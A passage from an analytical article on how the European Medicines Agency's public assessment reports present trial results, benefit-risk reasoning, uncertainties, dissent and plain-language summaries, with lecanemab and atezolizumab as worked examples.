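They also confirmed the drug bulletins' complaint about harms. All 27 applications reported a successful trial against placebo, but only 21 EPARs compared the safety results with placebo in numbers, and another two did so in words. For 25 applications, the reports gave the number of patients who stopped treatment because of adverse events. More worryingly, the researchers found no information on whether 89 of the trials had excluded suicidal patients, although many of these medicines are for people at risk of suicide. They could establish that the other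 48 trials had excluded them.

### Whether the reports leave out bad results

Critics sometimes treat three complaints about negative findings as one, though the evidence for each is different. An EPAR might omit a trial entirely, mention it without giving the results, or report a failure in language that makes it sound unimportant.

Neither Erhel and colleagues nor Picavet and colleagues documented a trial that an EPAR omitted altogether, but they could not have detected one, because both teams took their lists of trials from the EPARs themselves. Finding a missing trial requires an outside list, such as a trial registry or the company's dossier. The template allows such omissions, since the overview table covers only the trials the assessors consider relevant.

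Some failed trials never reach an EPAR because the company does not apply. Of the 36 companies the agency contacted about testing its new templates between 2023 and 2025, two cancelled their planned applications because the pivotal trial had missed its primary objective, according to EMA's *Revamp pilot report* (2026). Although this isn't a fault in the agency's reporting, anyone who uses EPARs to judge how often new medicines succeed will see too few failures.

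There is better evidence that EPARs mention some trials without giving important results. Erhel and colleagues identified 26 psychiatric applications for which a comparison with an existing treatment was relevant. In 9 of them, a trial had included an established medicine, but the EPAR compared the new and established medicines only with placebo, not with each other.

The committee's reason was that the established medicine is in these trials to test "assay sensitivity", meaning the trial's ability to detect an effect. If a medicine known to work does better than placebo, the trial can detect a real benefit. Such trials are often too small to show which of two active medicines is better. Still, the investigators had already collected the data, and a wide confidence interval would have shown readers how uncertain the comparison was. Prescribers would want to know that the established medicine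 did significantly better in nine of the 57 comparisons that Erhel and colleagues could calculate, while the new one did significantly better in four.

The clearest example of describing a bad result mildly also comes from the use of assay sensitivity. If neither the new medicine nor the established one beats placebo, the committee can call the trial "failed" instead of "negative". "Failed" implies that the trial was flawed, so the poor result does not count against the new medicine. This is sometimes right, for example when a trial recruits patients who are barely ill, since no medicine would show much benefit in them.

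Erhel and colleagues objected that a trial should not be dismissed just because an established medicine failed to beat placebo, since trials of psychiatric medicines often end without a significant difference. Setting such trials aside also introduces a bias, because both medicines are compared with the same placebo group. If the placebo patients do unusually well by chance, both medicines look worse, and the trial is more likely to count as failed. Suppose the two medicines are equally effective, the three groups are the same size, and each trial has a 50% chance of detecting the established medicine's effect. If the committee considers only trials in which the established medicine succeeded, it will on average overestimate the new one's effect by about a fifth. It is fairer to report every trial's result and explain why some deserve less weight.

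The EPARs for psychiatric medicines did, however, include many unwelcome results. Of the 125 comparisons with placebo that Erhel and colleagues could calculate for trials of initial treatment, 59 showed no significant difference. The EPAR for paliperidone injections, a maintenance treatment for schizophrenia, included two unsuccessful trials alongside one successful trial against an established medicine. In two other cases, nalmefene for reducing alcohol consumption and paliperidone tablets for schizoaffective disorder, the EPAR disclosed that the approved group of patients came from a subgroup analysis that the company had chosen after the trial. This is a weak basis for an approval, because anyone who tests enough subgroups will find one with a good result by chance. The published counts are therefore much better evidence that EPARs give incomplete numbers and interpret results generously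 than that they hide whole trials.

### Attempts to improve the reports

When the BMJ article appeared, the agency was already revising its reports for health technology assessment (HTA) bodies, which were also dissatisfied with them. These bodies advise national health systems on whether a medicine is worth paying for. They have to compare it with existing treatments, so they need the trial results in a form they can reuse. EMA and EUnetHTA, the European network of HTA bodies, began joint work on EPARs in 2010. Their *Report on the implementation of the EMA-EUnetHTA 21 work plan* (2023) traces the cooperation to a mandate from the High-Level Pharmaceutical Forum of 2008, which brought together governments, EU institutions, industry, health professionals and patients.

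Over two years, the partners revised the templates and introduced a standard table of the main efficacy results. They then checked ten products' EPARs to see whether assessors were using the new format. PMLive's *Updated EMA reports better suited to HTA needs*, a trade-press article from June 2014, summarises their findings, published in the journal Value in Health. Compliance was high, particularly with the new table. The partners still wanted a clearer discussion of each trial's patients, comparator, duration and endpoints. They wrote that some of this information might already have been in the reports but was not visible enough. They also asked for more attention to doses, contraindications, warnings and interactions with other medicines.

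They concluded, with suitable caution, that "it can be assumed that the quality of the documents has been improved". A completed table makes a result easier to find, but high compliance does not show that the rest of the trial description is adequate, and the reviewers found that it often was not. Ten reports are also a small sample, and the organisations that checked them had designed the changes. EMA later listed the improved reports among its key achievements with HTA bodies since 2012.

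No independent study appears to have applied the same checklist to EPARs from before and after the revision. Picavet and colleagues only covered EPARs up to July 2012, too early to see much effect. Erhel and colleagues included EPARs up to 2016, but half of theirs dated from 2008 or earlier, and they did not compare the quality of reporting over time. The reports may well have improved a good deal since 2012, but the evidence so far is mainly the agency's account of its own templates.

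The agency has since revised the templates again, in a project that began in 2022. The project introduced the current separation of facts from assessment and produced new clinical templates in late 2023. In 2026, EMA reported on the pilot in which companies filled in the factual parts. Across 11 applications, assessors kept a median of 74% of the companies' text on efficacy and 64% of their text on safety. The share of efficacy text they kept ranged from 22% to 99% across applications.

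Assessors can review a company's text critically and still keep much of it, since a correct patient count needs no rewriting. Their comments show what can go wrong when a company describes its own trials. Assessors removed interpretative and promotional language, added missing details about endpoints and estimands, and had to reconstruct some safety sections because the company had used the wrong set of data. If they had missed the data error, readers of the EPAR would have had little chance of noticing it, because the tables would have looked complete.

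## How the report weighs benefits against risks and records doubt and dissent

After describing the trials, the committee has to explain, in the benefit-risk chapter of the assessment report, why it thinks the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. *Benefit/risk assessment of medicinal products*, by the EMA official Kouroumalis (2019), quotes the broad definition of risk in Directive 2001/83, which covers any risk to patients' health or public health that relates to the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy. Poor efficacy can be a risk because a patient who takes a medicine that does not work may miss one that does. The directive sets no rule for how much harm a given benefit can justify, so the committee has to judge that for each medicine.

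### From personal judgement to a common structure

In its early years, the agency had no standard method for weighing benefits against risks. EUPATI's *Benefit-risk evaluation at the time of approval*, a training text for patients, repeats the criticism that assessors and committees relied on personal judgement rather than evidence. In 2008, the agency began a project to find better methods. It introduced a structured benefit-risk chapter in 2011 and started training assessors to use structured tools in 2012.

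Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst at the London School of Economics, led the project. Zafiropoulos and colleagues explain that the new chapter followed PrOACT-URL, a general method for making complex decisions. Each part of the name stands for a step.

| Letters | Step | What the committee has to ask | Nearest place in the 2025 template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pr | Problem | What is the medicine, and who would take it for what? | Therapeutic context |
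| O | Objectives | What should the medicine achieve, and which benefits and harms show whether it does? | Choice of key favourable and unfavourable effects |
| A | Alternatives | What are the options, such as the new medicine, a placebo or an existing treatment? | Available therapies; columns of the effects table |
| C | Consequences | How does each option perform on each effect? | Effects table |
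| T | Trade-offs | Are the benefits worth the harms? | Balance of benefits and risks |
| U | Uncertainty | What does the committee not know, and could it change the answer? | Two sections on uncertainties |
| R | Risk tolerance | How much doubt is acceptable for this disease? | No section of its own |
| L | Linked decisions | Is the answer consistent with earlier decisions? | No section of its own |

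Assessors can discuss the last two steps elsewhere in the chapter, and the guidance mentions previous regulatory decisions as a source. But without a dedicated section, assessors can easily leave these steps out. A reader may then be unable to tell whether the committee accepted weak evidence because the disease is severe, or whether it would accept the same evidence for a similar medicine.

PrOACT-URL can make a trade-off explicit without requiring the committee to calculate anything. Suppose a medicine prevents 20 strokes and causes 5 serious bleeds for every 1,000 patients. The benefits outweigh the harms unless one bleed is worse than four strokes. Readers who disagree with the committee can then say exactly where they disagree.

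### The chapter in order

In the 2025 template, EMA tells assessors to open with the therapeutic context: the disease, the approved use, the existing treatments and what patients still lack. They should then describe the main trials in half a page at most.

The next section gives the favourable effects. Assessors must state the results without praising them, so they may not write that a trial "convincingly" showed a great improvement. They should choose fewer than ten key effects, ideally fewer than seven, for the whole chapter, including both benefits and harms. They must also avoid counting the same effect twice. EMA's slides on the first year of the effects table list this as a common fault. One table for an arthritis medicine had separate rows for patients in remission and patients with low disease activity, although every patient in remission also counted as having low disease activity.

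A separate section covers the uncertainties about those benefits, such as an imprecise estimate, a poorly designed trial or conflicting results. The chapter then covers harms in the same two parts. Assessors select harms that the medicine could plausibly have caused, but when they report how often each one occurred, they count every case that emerged during treatment, whatever the investigators thought had caused it. Otherwise, a side effect could look rarer because someone had attributed some cases to other causes.

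The effects table brings the key results together, with a row for each effect and columns for the new medicine, the comparator and the uncertainties. It repeats material from the text so that readers can see the benefits and harms side by side.

Assessors give their opinion of the results only after that. They first consider whether the trials have demonstrated efficacy, which normally requires a statistically significant result. They then rank the effects by clinical importance and finally explain whether the benefits outweigh the harms. The template encourages assessors to make trade-offs explicit and to quantify them "if possible". Optional sections cover advice from outside experts, the reasons for a conditional authorisation, and letters from patients or other outsiders. The conclusion should be one or two sentences long.

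The template also has a section called "Areas for further treatment optimisation", which the agency deletes before it publishes the EPAR. In this section, intended mainly for cancer medicines, assessors can list questions that do not prevent approval, such as whether a lower dose would cause fewer side effects. Deleting it is hard to justify because, according to the template, the company will not necessarily do the research. University researchers and public funders might do it instead, and they would benefit most from the list.

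### How the committee reached a positive balance for lecanemab

The report on lecanemab (brand name Leqembi) shows how the chapter works when the decision is difficult. Lecanemab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The company, Eisai, ran one pivotal trial, which gave about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's either the medicine or a placebo for 18 months. The primary endpoint was the change in score on the CDR-SB, a scale of memory and daily functioning from 0 to 18, where higher scores mean greater impairment.

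In July 2024 the committee recommended refusing lecanemab. Scores had worsened by 1.21 points on the drug and 1.66 on placebo, according to EMA (2024), and the committee did not think this small difference counterbalanced the risk of serious side effects. Its main concern was ARIA, a group of abnormalities seen on brain scans. ARIA-E is swelling, and ARIA-H is bleeding in small spots or on the brain's surface. Most patients with ARIA notice nothing, but some have headaches, confusion or seizures, and a few have died.

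Eisai asked for a re-examination and proposed excluding people with two copies of the gene variant APOE4. Among trial patients who took lecanemab, 32.6% of those with two copies had ARIA-E, compared with 8.9% of the others. In November 2024 the committee recommended approval for people with one copy or none. The effects table in EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024) has seven rows for this group, including these four.

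| Effect over 18 months | Lecanemab | Placebo | Uncertainties and strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average worsening on the CDR-SB | 1.151 points | 1.730 points | Analysis chosen after the trial; difference 0.535 (95% confidence interval 0.293 to 0.778) |
| ARIA-E with symptoms | 1.6% | 0% | None given |
| ARIA-H | 12.9% | 6.8% | Isolated cases occur throughout treatment, so patients may need a scan after the first six months |
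| Brain haemorrhage larger than 1 cm | 4 of 757 (0.5%) | 2 of 764 (0.3%) | Also occurs throughout treatment; higher risk with medicines that prevent blood clots |

For every 1,000 patients treated, this means about 61 more people with ARIA-H, 16 more with symptomatic ARIA-E and 3 more with a large haemorrhage. In return, patients decline on average by about half a point less on an 18-point scale. The other two benefit rows, for separate tests of thinking and daily activities, also favour lecanemab. They support the main result but overlap with it, so they should not count as two further benefits.

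The table gives confidence intervals for the benefits but none for the harms. A rough calculation for large haemorrhages gives a range from 4 fewer to 9 more per 1,000 patients, so the trial was too small to show whether lecanemab increases this risk in the approved group. The table also omits the range of the CDR-SB scale, so a non-specialist cannot judge the size of the benefit.

The figures are also inconsistent. The two averages in the first row differ by 0.579 points, but the table gives the difference as 0.535. The text describes 0.535 as a 33.5% slowing of decline, although that percentage matches the larger difference. For the other two tests, the stated percentages are also higher than the averages in the table imply, at 27.9% instead of 25.6% and 39.2% instead of 33.3%. The most likely explanation is that the figures come from two analyses that treat missing data differently. The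 committee considered the more cautious analysis more relevant. The discrepancies are too small to change the conclusion, but a table meant to make the decision easier to check should not contain them.

The committee began its argument for approval with efficacy. It accepted a single pivotal trial because the result was statistically strong, the biological explanation was plausible and an earlier trial supported the finding. It conceded that the effect was small and that specialists disagree about how large an effect must be to matter to patients.

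The committee used additional analyses to show that the difference was worthwhile. In one, 53% of patients on placebo worsened by 1.5 points or more, compared with 35% on lecanemab. Another estimated that patients on placebo reached the same level of decline 6.1 months earlier than those on lecanemab. But this estimate assumes that patients decline at a steady rate, and the section on uncertainties says it is unclear whether that is plausible. A few pages later, the committee cites the 6.1 months in support of approval without repeating the caveat.

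To limit the risks, the committee excluded the patients at highest risk and restricted how doctors use the medicine. Patients already taking anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots, may not start lecanemab. Doctors must scan patients' brains before and during treatment and register every patient in a controlled access programme. The company must also run a safety study of all patients treated in the EU. The committee judged that, with these measures, the incidence of severe or symptomatic ARIA was "acceptably low" and the benefits outweighed the risks.

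The decision depends on those two words, but the chapter does not say what incidence would have been too high, or how many serious cases a delay of a few months would justify. Because the positive balance depends on restrictions, it also depends on whether hospitals can apply them. The European Commission later asked the committee whether its wording was clear enough for hospitals to do so, according to Alzheimer Europe's *European Medicines Agency reaffirms positive opinion on lecanemab to European Commission*. In February 2025 the committee decided that its opinion needed no update.

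### What the dissenting members wrote

Sixteen committee members signed a divergent position against approval. The committee has one member from each of the 27 member states and up to five co-opted members, so the decision was probably close. The recommendation mentions a majority but doesn't give the vote count.

The dissenters used nearly the same figures as the majority but reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that a company with only one pivotal trial needs a particularly compelling result, and that half a point on the scale did not meet that standard. Excluding people with two copies of the gene variant had lowered the risk, but 16.9% of the remaining patients on lecanemab still had some form of ARIA. The dissenters doubted that doctors outside a trial would detect and manage ARIA as well as the investigators had. They wrote that the access programme might help doctors select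 the right patients but would not make the medicine safer for them.

They were most worried about the deaths, which do not appear in the effects table. The text describes three patients who died with ARIA or a large haemorrhage while taking lecanemab in the trial's extension, one of whom belonged to the group for which the committee approved the medicine. It also mentions four deaths that doctors reported from countries where the medicine was already on sale. The table may omit these deaths because they occurred outside the placebo-controlled part of the trial, so there is no comparable figure for placebo. One patient on placebo also died with a large haemorrhage during the main trial, and the table omits that death too.

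The dissent also reports expert advice that the majority's concluding chapter leaves out. The agency had consulted a scientific advisory group of clinical experts and patient representatives. According to the dissenters, this group thought the effects in the trial were too small to be clinically relevant. The majority's chapter mentions the group only when discussing the burden of brain scans and genetic testing, and does not answer this objection. It does summarise letters from doctors, patients and associations, almost all of which supported approval.

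In 2004 Prescrire complained that EPARs ignored minority views. The later lecanemab report names the dissenters and gives their reasons in more than a page. This helps doctors, and the bodies that decide whether health systems should pay for a drug, see that experts with access to the full dossier disagreed and why.

But readers have to look for the dissent, which begins on page 340 of a 342-page report and gets one short sentence in the chapter's conclusion. The 2025 template requires the executive summary at the front to describe the majority's position without going into the details of any dissent. The agency also bases its short public notice of the opinion on that summary. A sentence giving the number of dissenters and their main reason would take up little space in either document.

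Divergent positions also record only open disagreement at the vote, and the majority does not have to reply to dissenters. Readers therefore depend on the two sections about uncertainties to learn about most doubts.

### When "overall survival is uncertain"

Zafiropoulos and colleagues, some of whom work at the EMA, examined how assessors write those sections. They read 64 EPARs for cancer medicines, published between 2011 and 2017, and found 263 uncertainties, about four per medicine. The descriptions had no consistent structure. Some named a weakness in the evidence, such as the lack of a randomised trial. Others gave only the consequence, such as unknown efficacy, or only the remedy, such as a request for more data.

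A doctor can't do much with the statement that "overall survival is uncertain" (nobody knows whether the medicine prolongs life), because it could describe at least three situations.

| Why the effect on survival is uncertain | What kind of doubt this creates | What the committee could do |
|---|---|---|
| Every patient in the trial took the new medicine, so there is no comparison group | Not enough information | Assume a benefit because tumours shrank, and require a randomised trial |
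| Most patients were still alive when the company analysed a randomised trial | Not enough information | Ask for the final survival results |
| Many patients in the comparison group switched to the new medicine when their cancer grew | Unreliable information | Ask for an analysis that adjusts for switching, and state its limits in the product information |

Waiting will probably resolve the second doubt. It will not resolve the first without another trial, and it may never resolve the third.

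Zafiropoulos and colleagues propose a scheme called CATS, in which assessors describe every uncertainty by its cause, the aspect of the medicine it affects, the type of doubt, and the strategy for dealing with it. For the second situation, an assessor might write: "Only 40 of the 300 patients had died at the time of the analysis (cause), so the committee does not have enough information (type) to know whether the medicine prolongs life compared with chemotherapy (aspect). The company must submit the final survival results by December 2028 (strategy)." This is longer than the original sentence, but a doctor can see from it what is missing and when to look again.

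The team began with three elements, one of which was the "issue". The researchers interpreted that word in different ways, so they split it into aspect and type, making four elements. Type remained the hardest to apply, because assessors rarely stated it and it was difficult to separate from the cause.

The researchers attributed 65% of the 263 uncertainties to the way the company had designed its trials or developed the medicine. In theory, better planning could have prevented these. In 75% of cases, the problem was too little information. Unreliable information was more common for rare-disease medicines (28%) than for others (13%). Medicines without a randomised main trial had more uncertainties, especially about safety.

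The researchers also found that the committee's main strategy was to reduce the uncertainty in 67% of cases and to acknowledge it in the rest, for example with a warning. They counted assumptions as a way of reducing uncertainty, so the 67% is less reassuring than it looks. If the committee assumes that a medicine that shrinks tumours also prolongs life, it may be right, but the assumption adds no evidence.

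The scheme does not measure how serious a doubt is. Zafiropoulos and colleagues suggest that readers can partly infer this from the strategy, since a demand for a new trial implies a more serious doubt than a line in the product information. But this works only if the committee chose a suitable strategy. For lecanemab, the committee relied on the study of all treated patients to answer questions about long-term harm. The dissenters objected that its results would be hard to interpret without untreated patients for comparison. An assessor could describe that uncertainty with all four elements and still leave the reader wrongly believing that the study would resolve it.

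The evidence for CATS is also preliminary. The sample included only approved cancer medicines, and its newest reports are now nine years old. Two experienced assessors found the scheme generally understandable, but the researchers did not test whether different assessors would classify the same uncertainty the same way, or whether readers understand the longer descriptions better. They present the scheme as a starting point and say it needs validation.

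The agency is planning a different change. *Revamp update* (Pothet, 2026) describes a revised template in which assessors will name the remaining uncertainties in the existing sections and explain in the later discussion how the committee will deal with them. The template is an improvement because it makes clear that assessors should provide both. But it puts them in different places, whereas CATS keeps them together. The lecanemab report shows the danger of separating them, since the caveat about the 6.1-month estimate is in one section and the committee's use of the estimate is in another. The revised template will also remove the effects table's column for references, where assessors can identify the trial behind a result.

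### Doubts that assessors remove before approval

Assessors must remove resolved uncertainties from the final chapter. For benefits, EMA also tells them to delete doubts that have "not been fully resolved but no longer being pursued". Neither kind appears there, so a reader cannot tell whether the company disproved a doubt or the assessors stopped pursuing it.

The rule for harms is better. Assessors must still delete unresolved doubts that they no longer pursue, but if the committee has dealt with an important issue through a warning, a condition or a further study, they should summarise it in the chapter and explain it more fully in the earlier discussion of safety. A reader is therefore more likely to learn how the committee settled a concern about a side effect than how it settled one about efficacy.

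Deleting most resolved doubts makes the chapter easier to use. A review can generate dozens of questions, many about missing tables or unclear definitions. If all of them stayed in, doctors would struggle to find the few that should affect how they treat patients.

But the harm can be serious if a doubt ended without new evidence. Suppose assessors suspect that a medicine does not work in people over 75. The doubt might end because the company provides new data showing that it does, because the company argues from biology that age should make no difference, or because the assessors decide that the question is not worth another round. New data would justify much more confidence than the other two outcomes. If a later study finds no benefit in older patients, doctors would want to know whether the committee had foreseen the problem and what had persuaded it to go ahead.

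Deletion also limits what researchers can learn from EPARs. The 263 uncertainties in the cancer study are those left in the reports at approval, so they do not show how many doubts the assessors raised or which kinds companies usually resolve.

The agency could keep the chapter short and still preserve this information by applying its rule for harms to benefits too. Assessors would write one sentence about each important doubt about efficacy that they had resolved or stopped pursuing, explaining why they did so.

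The lecanemab report is unusually informative in this respect because the company, Eisai, appealed. It contains the benefit-risk chapters for both the refusal in July and the approval in November, with more than 160 pages between them on Eisai's arguments and the committee's assessment of them. Readers can follow each objection from the first chapter to the second. If Eisai had proposed the narrower use before the first opinion, the report would have contained only the second chapter.

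## The summary written for the public

The assessment report on lecanemab is 342 pages long, and the agency publishes these reports only in English. Patients who want to know why the EU approved a medicine are more likely to read the plain-language medicine overview. The overview is the first thing people see when they look up a medicine on the EMA website, according to *EPAR summaries* (Blake, 2014), a training talk that one of the agency's medical writers gave to patient reviewers.

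### Two pages of questions and answers

The principles behind the overview come from a reflection paper, EMA's *EPAR summary for the public* (2006). At the time, the agency published an abstract with each EPAR, but conceded that these were often too technical for general readers. It replaced them with a two-page question-and-answer summary, which it translates into all the EU's official languages. Writers were to address the "average layperson", who might know nothing about the disease or its treatment. The agency assumed that well-informed patients would look up the scientific assessment instead. This leaves little for people who want more than the basics but cannot follow a technical report in English.

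The left-hand column below gives the questions in use by 2014, and the right-hand column gives the matching instructions from the 2006 template.

| Question | What writers should cover |
|---|---|
| What is the medicine and what is it used for? | Active substance, form, disease and patients |
| How is it used? | Dose, length of treatment, special handling |
| How does it work? | Main mechanism, and whether the medicine cures, prevents, slows or only relieves the disease |
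| What benefits have been seen in studies? | Patients, comparator, endpoints and results of the pivotal trials |
| What are the risks? | Serious or very common side effects, and who must not take the medicine |
| Why has it been approved? | The committee's conclusion on benefits and risks |
| What measures are being taken to ensure its safe and effective use? | Main elements of the risk management plan |

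None of these questions covers the committee's remaining doubts. The 2006 template had an optional section on information the agency was still waiting for, but only for medicines authorised conditionally or under exceptional circumstances. For an ordinary approval, writers have to fit any doubts into their answers about benefits or the reasons for approval.

EMA's medical writers draft the overview from the product information and the committee's adopted report. The product team, patient and consumer organisations, the two rapporteurs and the company then review it. In 2006 the agency promised to treat companies' comments critically so as to keep commercial interests out of the text. Blake estimated that around half of the comments from patients and consumers led to changes. The patients and consumers do not receive the source documents, so they can check whether the summary makes sense on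 its own, but they can't tell if the writers left out an important doubt.

The basic format has changed little. In 2006 the trials and their results had separate headings, but by 2014 a single question covered both. EMA has since renamed the summary the "medicine overview". EMA says it has adapted and enhanced the detailed format over time, but it still refers readers to the 2006 paper for the main principles.

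### Forty readers and one summary

Companies must test their package leaflets on members of the public. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (Raynor and Bryant, 2013) applied the same test to the agency's summary for Bondronat. Bondronat lowers high calcium levels caused by tumours and helps prevent fractures in people whose breast cancer has spread to the bones.

The researchers recruited 40 people from the Leeds area, in four rounds of ten. They excluded health professionals and anyone who had the disease or took the medicine, and allowed no more than two graduates in each round. Participants read the summary at their own pace. An interviewer then asked them to find 19 points of information and explain each one in their own words. A point met the target if 90% of participants found it and 90% of those understood it.

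One group read the original summary on paper and another read it on screen. In each format, it met the target on only 6 of the 19 points. After each of these rounds, Raynor rewrote the summary and tested the new version on ten new people. The revised summary met the target on 14 points on paper and 16 on screen. The researchers counted 8 out of 9 (89%) as a pass. Under a strict 90% rule, the scores would still have risen, from 5 to 14 on paper and from 4 to 15 on screen.

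The table gives the number of readers, out of ten, who both found and understood the answer.

| Question | Paper, original | Paper, revised | Screen, original | Screen, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the purpose of this report? | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| What can the tablets do to the food pipe? | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| What two things did the committee weigh up? | 7 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Which group of patients got a new bone problem first? | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
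| How does the medicine prevent fractures? | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 |

The food pipe question is the most worrying because it concerns a safety warning. All 20 readers of the original found the relevant passage, but none could explain the danger. The original mentioned the food pipe in both the instructions for use and the section on risks, without connecting the two. Raynor explained in both places what the problem was and why patients had to take precautions.

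The explanation of the report's purpose was in italics in a box at the top. One participant said people would skip the box, thinking it was "the boring bit". In the revision, Raynor moved this text into the main document under its own heading. He also added numbered headings and a list of contents, broke long sentences into bullet points, replaced "hypercalcaemia" with "high calcium levels", and put the design and results of each group of trials together. Since he made all these changes at once, the study cannot show which helped most.

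Some simplifications lose information. The original gave the frequency of an inflamed food pipe as between 1 and 10 patients in 100. The revised text gave it as less than 1 in 10, which is easier to read but would also be true of a side effect that affects one patient in a million.

Better layout also did not guarantee that people understood the evidence of benefit. Only half of the people who read on screen could say which group in the bone trials had a new problem first, both before and after the revision. After the revision, fewer people could explain how the medicine prevents fractures.

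Ten readers per round is too few for precise comparisons. For example, only three readers of the original on paper could say how many patients got a fever, compared with nine who read it on screen. The researchers tested one summary, in English, and used the same 19 questions to guide the revisions and to measure their success. They also had an interest in the method, since Raynor co-founded the company that ran the tests and Bryant managed it. Still, changes from 0 to 9 or 10 readers, on paper and again on screen, are too large to attribute to chance. An earlier Danish study by Askehave and Zethsen (2008), which Raynor and Bryant cite, also found that most participants did not think the summaries were understandable and useful.

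It is unclear how much the agency used these results. EMA staff encouraged the study, and the single question on trials and benefits that Blake presented in 2014 matches the advice to keep each trial's design and results together. But Blake did not mention the study, and the agency does not appear to have said publicly whether it prompted the change. Raynor and Bryant also suggested presenting the summary with the package leaflet, so that the summary could concentrate on the trials and the decision. The agency had not adopted this suggestion by 2014, as the summary still had its own section on how to use the medicine.

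### What the overviews left out about cancer drugs

People can understand every sentence of an overview and still misjudge the medicine if the writers left out the doubts. Davis, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians*, looked for such omissions by comparing three documents on each drug with its assessment report. These were the summary of product characteristics for prescribers, the overview and the package leaflet. The study covered 29 cancer drugs that the EU first authorised between 2017 and 2019, for 32 indications.

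The evidence for these drugs was often weak. For 23 of the 32 indications, nobody had shown at the time of approval that the drug extended life or improved quality of life, and the approval rested on surrogate endpoints. The assessment reports raised doubts about the reliability or relevance of the benefits for 31 indications. For 8 indications, the assessors could not reach a consensus that the benefits outweighed the risks.

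| Information given accurately | Prescribers' summary | Overview | Package leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| How investigators studied the drug | 31 of 32 (97%) | 75–100%, depending on the detail | None |
| Benefit on the main endpoints | 31 (97%) | 24 (75%) | None |
| Whether or not there was evidence of longer life | 23 (72%) | 4 (13%) | None |
| Whether or not there was evidence of better quality of life | 8 (25%) | None | None |
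| The regulators' doubts about the benefit | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

The paper's abstract puts the number of overviews with accurate information on benefits at 25 rather than 24, a minor discrepancy. The overviews described fairly well what the investigators measured and found, but they explained poorly whether those results meant that patients lived longer or better.

The omissions about survival also favoured the drugs. Seven indications had evidence of a significant survival benefit, and the overviews reported it for four of them. The other 25 had no such evidence, and the researchers found no overview that made this clear.

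Some overviews also made weak comparisons look stronger than they were. For 14 indications, at least one main trial had no comparison group, but only 6 of the overviews made this clear. The overview for Kymriah, a treatment made from the patient's own immune cells, did not. The agency wrote that Kymriah's results in children and young adults with leukaemia were "better than results seen with" other cancer medicines. Readers could easily take this to mean that a trial had compared the treatments directly, but every patient in the main trial had received Kymriah.

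The overview for Rubraca, an ovarian cancer drug, gave a response rate of 65%, which came from a subgroup the company had defined after the trial. The rate in the main group was 54%. For Besremi, which treats a blood cancer, neither the overview nor the prescribers' summary disclosed that the drug had failed on the trial's original primary endpoint. It succeeded on another endpoint only after the company doubled the margin by which Besremi could do worse than the comparator and still count as equally good.

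The writers rarely stated whether a drug could cure the disease or only hold it back, although the 2006 template included an instruction to do so. The researchers judged that 28 of the 32 indications were not curative. Patients often misjudge whether a treatment can cure them. In a 2023 talk at the EMA, *The good, the bad, and the uncertain*, Davis cited a study of 1,193 people with advanced lung or bowel cancer. About 70% of those with lung cancer and 80% of those with bowel cancer mistakenly believed that chemotherapy might cure them.

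The package leaflets gave no information about benefits in trials, but 94% explained how the drug works, with phrases such as "helps your immune system to fight your cancer". A patient could reasonably read these as claims that the drug is effective. Davis reported a consensus exercise in which only 12% of participants considered an explanation of how a drug works essential, while 92% said the same of its effect on patients in trials and 79% of what is still unknown about its benefits.

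Davis and colleagues set a demanding standard, counting a document as inaccurate if it left out information in a way that might lead readers to overestimate the benefit. A two-page summary has to leave out a great deal. They also analysed texts and did not test readers, so they cannot say how many patients were misled. Cancer drugs reach the market on surrogate endpoints more often than many other medicines do, so the problem may be smaller for those medicines. But a two-page summary has room for a sentence on whether a drug extends life.

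### How atezolizumab looked in the report and the overview

Atezolizumab (brand name Tecentriq) is an antibody that helps the immune system attack tumours. In July 2017 the committee recommended it for two cancers, including urothelial carcinoma, which affects the bladder and urinary tract. The approved uses covered patients who had already received platinum-based chemotherapy or could not take the drug cisplatin.

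The agency wrote in the overview that, in a study of 931 patients, those on Tecentriq "lived slightly longer" (8.6 months, compared with 8 months on chemotherapy), "although the difference could be due to chance". Davis and colleagues listed this as potentially misleading because the trial was meant to show longer survival and had failed to. They contrasted it with the assessment report's statement that there were "substantial uncertainties" about the drug's efficacy in this cancer.

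In EMA's *Assessment report Tecentriq* (2017), the phrase "substantial uncertainties" appears in a divergent position signed by six committee members, including the rapporteur, who led the assessment. A seventh member dissented only on the patients who could not take cisplatin. The majority judged the drug at least as effective as chemotherapy in previously treated patients, with milder side effects. A summary of the committee's decision would naturally follow the majority, but readers would surely want to know that the rapporteur had voted against approval.

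The overview was also more candid about survival than the criticism suggests. The death rate was 15% lower on atezolizumab (95% confidence interval 1% to 27% lower), which would normally count as statistically significant. But the investigators had planned their tests in a fixed order, and because an earlier test had failed, they could not claim success on this one. The assessment report therefore gave the figures "for descriptive purposes only". "Could be due to chance" is a fair way to explain that to a general reader. It seems harsh that Davis and colleagues still counted this overview among the 25 that failed to report a lack of evidence for longer survival.

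But the two averages and the phrase "slightly longer" don't show the trade-off that patients faced. Survival was better on chemotherapy for about the first seven months and better on atezolizumab after that. Tumours shrank in 13.4% of patients in both groups, but the response lasted a median of 21.7 months on atezolizumab and 7.4 months on chemotherapy. The committee concluded that only a small proportion of patients clearly benefited, and it knew of no way to identify them in advance. A patient choosing atezolizumab was therefore accepting a worse outlook in the first months for a small chance of a long response.

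For patients who could not take cisplatin, the committee had no direct comparison of atezolizumab with another treatment. Tumours shrank in 22.7% of patients on atezolizumab, compared with 36.1% in earlier research on a standard combination of two chemotherapy drugs. The dissenters warned that approval could deprive some of these patients of an effective treatment, and wanted results from a randomised trial still under way. Early data from that trial soon supported their caution. EMA's *Assessment report* (2018), dated ten months after the committee's opinion, covers the company's request to restrict the drug's use in this cancer. Among patients who could not take cisplatin, the EU then limited the drug to those whose tumours had enough of the protein it targets. Davis and colleagues found that neither doctors nor patients had learned of the regulators' concerns about efficacy from the documents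 written for them.

### Evidence for clearer wording

The usual descriptions of surrogate endpoints are easy to misunderstand. In the overview for the kidney cancer drug Fotivda, the agency wrote that patients "lived for longer without their disease worsening". This refers to progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. A drug can lengthen that time without helping anyone live longer. Davis told the agency about research by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that patients and the public took several such descriptions to mean that people lived longer.

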